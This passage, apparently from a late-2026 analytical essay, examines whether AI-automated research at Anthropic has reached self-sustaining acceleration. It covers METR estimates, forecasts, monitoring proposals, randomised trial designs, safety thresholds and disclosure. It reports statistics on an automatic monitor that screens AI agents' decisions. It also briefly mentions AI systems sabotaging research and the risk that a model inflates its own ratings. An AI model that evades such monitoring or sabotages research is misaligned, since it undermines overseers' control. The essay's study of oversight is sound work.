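| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 13.5 |

If METR's central figures are right and better algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old pace of progress, AI has made algorithmic progress at Anthropic about 2.2 times as fast. That speedup is consistent with a reproduction factor of about 0.8 in the middle column and about 0.45 in the last. The last column is more realistic because training runs have kept growing, and bigger models are better at research whatever algorithms they use.

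On these assumptions, a factor of one throughout the year would have at least tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, so Anthropic was probably below the threshold for most of that time, though it may have recently approached or crossed it. This conclusion is weaker if good ideas run out more slowly. With λ and β both at 0.5, a year at a factor of one would raise the pace only 1.7-fold in the middle column and 3.7-fold in the last. The factor could also have been higher if there is a long delay before new models help with research.

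According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the biggest surprise in the doubled pace of progress was how much research labour each gain in capability had produced. The step in the loop from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger than before. The pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of compute shortages, that extra labour achieves almost nothing. But this doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

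The last step, from effort to progress, also looks a little stronger to Davidson, because METR thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If AI didn't cause the speed-up, then unless hiring or experimental compute also grew faster, the same effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would mean a higher return to research effort.

METR's evidence makes the 9 per cent in the September calibration more believable but does not raise it. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers at Anthropic needed about a tenfold gain in labour to double the company's pace. Spread over a year in which the company's index rose by about 29 points, that gain comes to 8 per cent per point, or less if AI was already helping at the start. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". METR saw no significant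 bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

### Why a factor above one might not last

Even a correct estimate above one would apply only to the present. Forethought describes accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve, in which growth first speeds up, then slows and stops. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would follow this pattern on a smaller scale.

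Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if the second process used no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. The feedback weakens well before that limit, because the second process uses a shrinking share of the total. If the reproduction factor for improvements to the second process starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 once that process is twice as efficient, when overall efficiency has risen by only a third.

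AI's help is likely to be uneven in this way because some improvements are much easier to check than others. A computer can quickly measure whether a finished model runs faster, while testing a new network design may require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with running models than with designing them.

Fixed limits could also end a spurt. For example, chip code that already runs at half of its possible efficiency has room for only about five successive gains of 15 per cent. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve.

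The available training compute could also limit progress. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves it at 100 until training compute increases. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend on scale this strictly, but the example shows how automated research could produce discoveries that a company can't yet use.

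AI could also keep accelerating at research while improving slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow capability*, which helps AI find better algorithms, from *broad capability*, which makes AI useful in the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the research loop to continue. The reproduction factor has to exceed one by enough to offset any weakening of the link between better algorithms and broad capability if broad capability is to accelerate too. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakened that link by 0.2 per cent, and β were 1, the factor would have to be above 1.2.

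Narrow acceleration would probably show up first in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Models might solve famous mathematical problems while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or messy data. Both the ECI and METR's estimate for Anthropic rely heavily on well-specified tasks, so they would detect this acceleration more easily than they would detect slow progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow acceleration could broaden if a system that is good only at optimisation discovered an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

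### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts that people cite in this debate are about fast progress or full automation, so they can come true whether the reproduction factor is above or below one.

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

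The two groups' median estimates were much closer, at 20.5 and 18 per cent, when they imagined AI that beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. They would have learned little from results on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day at most, because many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. METR calls the findings only suggestive, because the groups were small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

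The event in the question now looks more likely than it did then. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, and METR found a further near-doubling at Anthropic from October 2025. If both estimates are right and apply to the same company, progress there is about 3.7 times as fast as in early 2024. To count as the event, progress would have to stay above three times the earlier average for two years, and even then growing inputs could be responsible for much of the speedup.

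Clark's 60 per cent forecast for the end of 2028 is about automation. In May 2026 he described the event as "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". Such a system could exist even if each successor took longer to build than the last.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts automation, but expects acceleration to follow. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They defined it as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

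In their analysis, automation by 2027 does not depend on a factor above one. Extending the recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up from automation, puts the Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that researchers report puts it in mid-2028. Only some of their methods include feedback, and the method that includes it most fully gives a median of February 2027 when they require it to match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

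The group's forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because of improvements to the model rather than new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. When METR's figures implied a speed-up of that size, the group moved its forecasts earlier but could not say with confidence which part of the model had been wrong.

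Others changed their minds in the same month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Unlike most of the others, that extrapolation requires strong feedback.

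## How could companies and outsiders monitor these indicators?

Outsiders know little about AI-driven research beyond what companies choose to publish. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on the subject for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), warned that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

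They also doubted that more data would end the disagreement. Participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau had different assumptions about how research works, so they could interpret the same figures differently. If AI's share of the work rises, for instance, the first group sees the start of explosive progress, while the second sees people becoming the bottleneck. Settling the disagreement requires measuring how much AI progress speeds up further AI research.

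### What the main proposals would measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 14 measures that range from benchmark results to software that tracks how researchers spend their time. Many concern oversight, meaning whether people check AI's work as closely as its growing role requires. For example, if AI took part in more major decisions while making more errors, oversight would probably be falling behind.

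The other proposals differ in what they would measure and how early they would warn.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Who holds the data | How early it would warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Automation, progress and oversight | Mostly companies, though outsiders can estimate staff numbers and compute use | Tests of research skill early, changes in staffing late |
| Toner and colleagues | Benchmarks and signs of automation inside companies | Outsiders can run many benchmarks; companies hold the rest | Benchmarks early, internal signs as automation happens |
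| Cunningham and colleagues | Each part of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration | Companies | Before the reproduction factor reaches one, if companies measure often enough |
| Anthropic | AI's share of research, oversight of AI agents and use of compute | Anthropic | As automation happens, without showing whether gains compound |

Headcount could be an especially late signal. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each of them more productive. A company could therefore keep hiring almost until AI can do all the research.

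Anthropic's oversight figures show how much of the checking AI already does. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor examined more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These figures help in judging whether Anthropic controls its agents, but not whether its research is accelerating.

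Only the data that Cunningham and colleagues request would be enough to calculate a reproduction factor. They ask companies for the training compute of models released since 2024, total research spending, and how much of that spending goes to people, experiments and AI labour. They would also like staff numbers by seniority and estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales.

Chan and colleagues' list partly overlaps with these indicators. It includes improvements in efficiency and the "capital share", the share of research spending that goes to compute. But the capital share combines two very different uses of compute, running experiments and running AI labour. If one company spends 30 per cent of its budget on people, 60 per cent on experiments and 10 per cent on AI labour, while another spends 30, 20 and 50 per cent, both have a capital share of 70 per cent. If the return to research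 effort is 1 and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, the first company's reproduction factor is 0.1 and the second's is 0.5.

### Giving teams different models

Even complete spending data would leave out how much a better model improves research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for a randomised trial that compares better AI with worse AI.

Imagine a company with 40 teams that look for better training methods. It has two models trained with the same amount of compute, but the newer one was trained with algorithms four times as efficient. The company pairs teams that work on similar problems and flips a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the newer model for three months. All teams have the same budget for experiments and for running agents.

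The outcome measured should be research progress, because counts of code or experiments are hard to interpret. A separate group could retest every improvement with a fixed amount of compute, without knowing which team found it, and then add up each team's gains in algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose teams with the newer model progress 1.5 times as fast. In the Jones law, a fourfold rise in efficiency divides the growth rate by 4^β if research effort stays the same, so the newer model has to speed up research by more than that to keep progress accelerating:

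reproduction factor = ln(speed-up from the newer model) ÷ (β × ln 4)

| How quickly ideas run out (β) | Speed-up needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Reproduction factor if the speed-up is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.29 |

The company would still have to estimate β from its longer record of progress. But the trial would replace the surveys and rules of thumb that researchers now use to estimate how much uplift speeds up research.

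The main difficulty is that the comparison needs many teams, because research results vary enormously. Many teams find nothing for months, and one discovery can outweigh all the others. Suppose a team one standard deviation above the typical team achieves 2.7 times as much. The company would then need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true speed-up of 1.5. With 20 in each, a measured speed-up of 1.5 would have a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.8, so the company could not be sure that the newer model had helped at all.

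The company could run the trial with fewer teams by having each one use both models in turn. If half of the variation comes from lasting differences between teams, 48 teams would be enough. But the trial would then last six months. At Anthropic's recent pace, the company's index would rise by about 15 points in that time, so the result would describe models the company no longer used. Teams would also keep the code and ideas gained from the newer model when they switched back to the older one.

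The trial would need about twice as many teams to distinguish a speed-up of 1.5 from the threshold of 2 in the table's second row as to distinguish it from no speed-up. Teams also share discoveries, so those with the older model would benefit from their colleagues' better one, and the trial would underestimate the difference. Keeping the groups apart would prevent this but would slow the research the company wanted to measure.

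The trial would slow the company's research even without that separation. If the newer model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the half of the teams using the older model would make a third less progress, and the company as a whole would make a sixth less. A less disruptive option is to give each new model to a random half of the teams a few weeks early. No team would have to go back to an older model, but a few weeks is too short for most research to produce results.

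### Varying the computing power

A second coin flip could decide which teams get twice as much compute for experiments, which would show whether chips are becoming the bottleneck. Suppose the extra compute makes teams with the older model 1.3 times as fast, and the newer model without extra compute makes teams 1.5 times as fast. If the two gains multiply, teams with both should be 1.95 times as fast. A result of 2.3 would mean that extra compute speeds up teams with the newer model more than teams with the older one, so a chip shortage would also hold them back more.

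Detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many teams as detecting an equally large effect of the model alone, so a trial with human teams is probably impractical. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. A company could start hundreds of them from the same code, vary their models and computing power, and keep them from seeing one another's work.

If results varied as much as in the example with human teams, comparing two models would take about 190 runs. At $10,000 per run, the limit METR set for agents in its speedrun test, that would cost $1.9 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every 25 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the price is no obstacle for a leading company. But such a trial measures what AI achieves alone, while AI has so far contributed mostly by helping people.

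A survey of managers would cost even less. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking them how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both doubled. The next table shows the accurate answers if labour and compute had equal weight and doubling both made progress 1.62 times as fast (λ = 0.7). The last column adds a question about having ten times as many researchers.

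| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.8 |

The proposed questions would hardly help, because no manager can tell a 22 per cent gain from a 30 per cent gain, and the two imply opposite conclusions about a shortage of chips. Asking about a tenfold increase in staff would distinguish the cases much better, but few managers have seen such growth with the same chips, so they would be guessing.

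Outsiders could at least improve the wording of companies' employee surveys. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that independent researchers write the survey they want and let companies run it. This would have avoided some of the problems with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees.

### When the numbers come under pressure

Companies have reason to overstate these figures to impress investors and customers, and to understate them to stay below their own safety thresholds. Chan and colleagues expect companies to leave out weak benchmark results, and they warn that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

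Companies could easily manipulate some figures by choosing which dates to report. Anthropic's data on how it divides its compute, for example, cover a single week in July 2026. That division is very different in a week when a large training run starts and a week when one has just ended, so a company could choose the more flattering week. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but an outsider could prevent it by choosing the dates at random after the period has ended.

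Anthropic's automation index has a different weakness, because a Claude model does the rating. If a new version of Claude gives the same work higher ratings, the index rises. The company could check for this by having the new version re-rate old tasks and having people rate a sample.

Tests can also stop working without manipulation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but less confidently than before. A blog post also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that even the tasks behind METR's time horizons have become too easy, although their designers tried to avoid this.

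Efficiency measures have no maximum score, so they stay useful for longer. But Chan and colleagues note that these measures don't capture the highest level a model can reach. For example, scoring 50 per cent on a test could take fewer resources every year while the best score stayed at 75 per cent.

Outside reviewers can catch some of these problems, depending on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August document for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. For the November assessment of the company's pace, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether important conclusions depended on it, so readers know that they have to take most of the case on trust.

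Another evaluator with the same access could make that trust more reasonable. If two independent teams saw the same hidden evidence and reached similar estimates, the result would depend less on one team's judgement. Anthropic intends to make this possible by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk staff.

Accurate figures can still arrive too late. Anthropic's August document described its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At its recent pace of 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would rise by about 9 points in that time. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between public models and those inside companies to widen if research accelerates. A company could keep its published figures from falling further behind by reporting whenever its index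 had risen by, say, 5 points. For Anthropic, that would have meant a report about every four months at its earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, and would mean one about every two months at the recent pace.

### What already depends on them

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions: the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than more compute or other inputs.

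In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this claim on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

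If the threshold counts expected speed-ups, a company can act before they happen. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement, and a company could postpone crossing the threshold by lowering its expectations.

The threshold is also based only on the pace of progress, so a company could cross it with a reproduction factor below one, or stay under it for years with a factor above one.

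Other companies have set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classed self-improvement as "critical" if AI produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also have met the threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework included a level at which the use of AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A company can be well past Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

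The newer monitoring proposals have no such thresholds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues do not specify how much automation would be too much, and that Anthropic has not said which values of its published metrics would trigger limits. The paper also criticizes Anthropic's metrics because none of them measures how well staff understand the research. A company could have a person approve every experiment and still no longer understand why its models are improving.

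Existing laws barely cover these indicators. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could mention automated research, but Toner and colleagues found that the early transparency laws did not focus on signs of it. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that companies have provided most of the public information about AI's risks and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

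Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before the standards exist. If the standards don't cover the pace of research, an auditor could approve a company's controls without examining the feedback.

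Proposals to slow AI development would need better measurements than these. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

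Such a wait would lengthen the delay in the feedback loop. In Burtsev's model, a longer delay slows growth above the threshold but does not move the threshold. With a reproduction number of 2, adding 90 days to a six-month delay would raise the shortest time in which a lead can double from six months to about nine. To enforce the rule, inspectors would need to know when a company first used each model for research, which they could not learn from product launches.

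Limits on computing power would be easier to check. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But inspectors who counted only chips would miss self-sustaining acceleration, because it can happen without additional chips. They would also need data on efficiency and on how much of the compute runs AI systems that do research.

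### How much should companies disclose?

Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the redacted material could speed up other developers. This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety, because sharing between companies can push the reproduction factor of the whole group above one. Publishing the details of a successful training method could do more harm than good.

Companies have other reasons to keep particular measures secret. Chan and colleagues warn that reports of AI systems sabotaging research could reveal weaknesses that attackers might exploit. Publishing researchers' goals could expose a company's strategy, and recording researchers' screens would intrude on their privacy.

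The case for disclosure is that governments and the public otherwise have to make decisions without knowing how fast AI is improving. Anthropic itself made this case in September, writing that companies should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Its earlier statement, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, argued that disclosure rules would help policymakers judge whether AI needs further regulation.

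The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the most useful results are ratios. A company could report how much faster its teams worked with a newer model without giving competitors a method to copy, although the result might encourage them to invest more in automation. Figures for growth in algorithmic efficiency are more sensitive. Although Chan and colleagues rated their sensitivity as low to moderate, since leading companies might want to advertise them, Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report.

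For sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. But an average could hide a company above the threshold. If three companies had reproduction factors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2, the average would be 0.73, and the industry would appear safely below it. A government would need each company's figure, and it could publish the highest one without naming the company.
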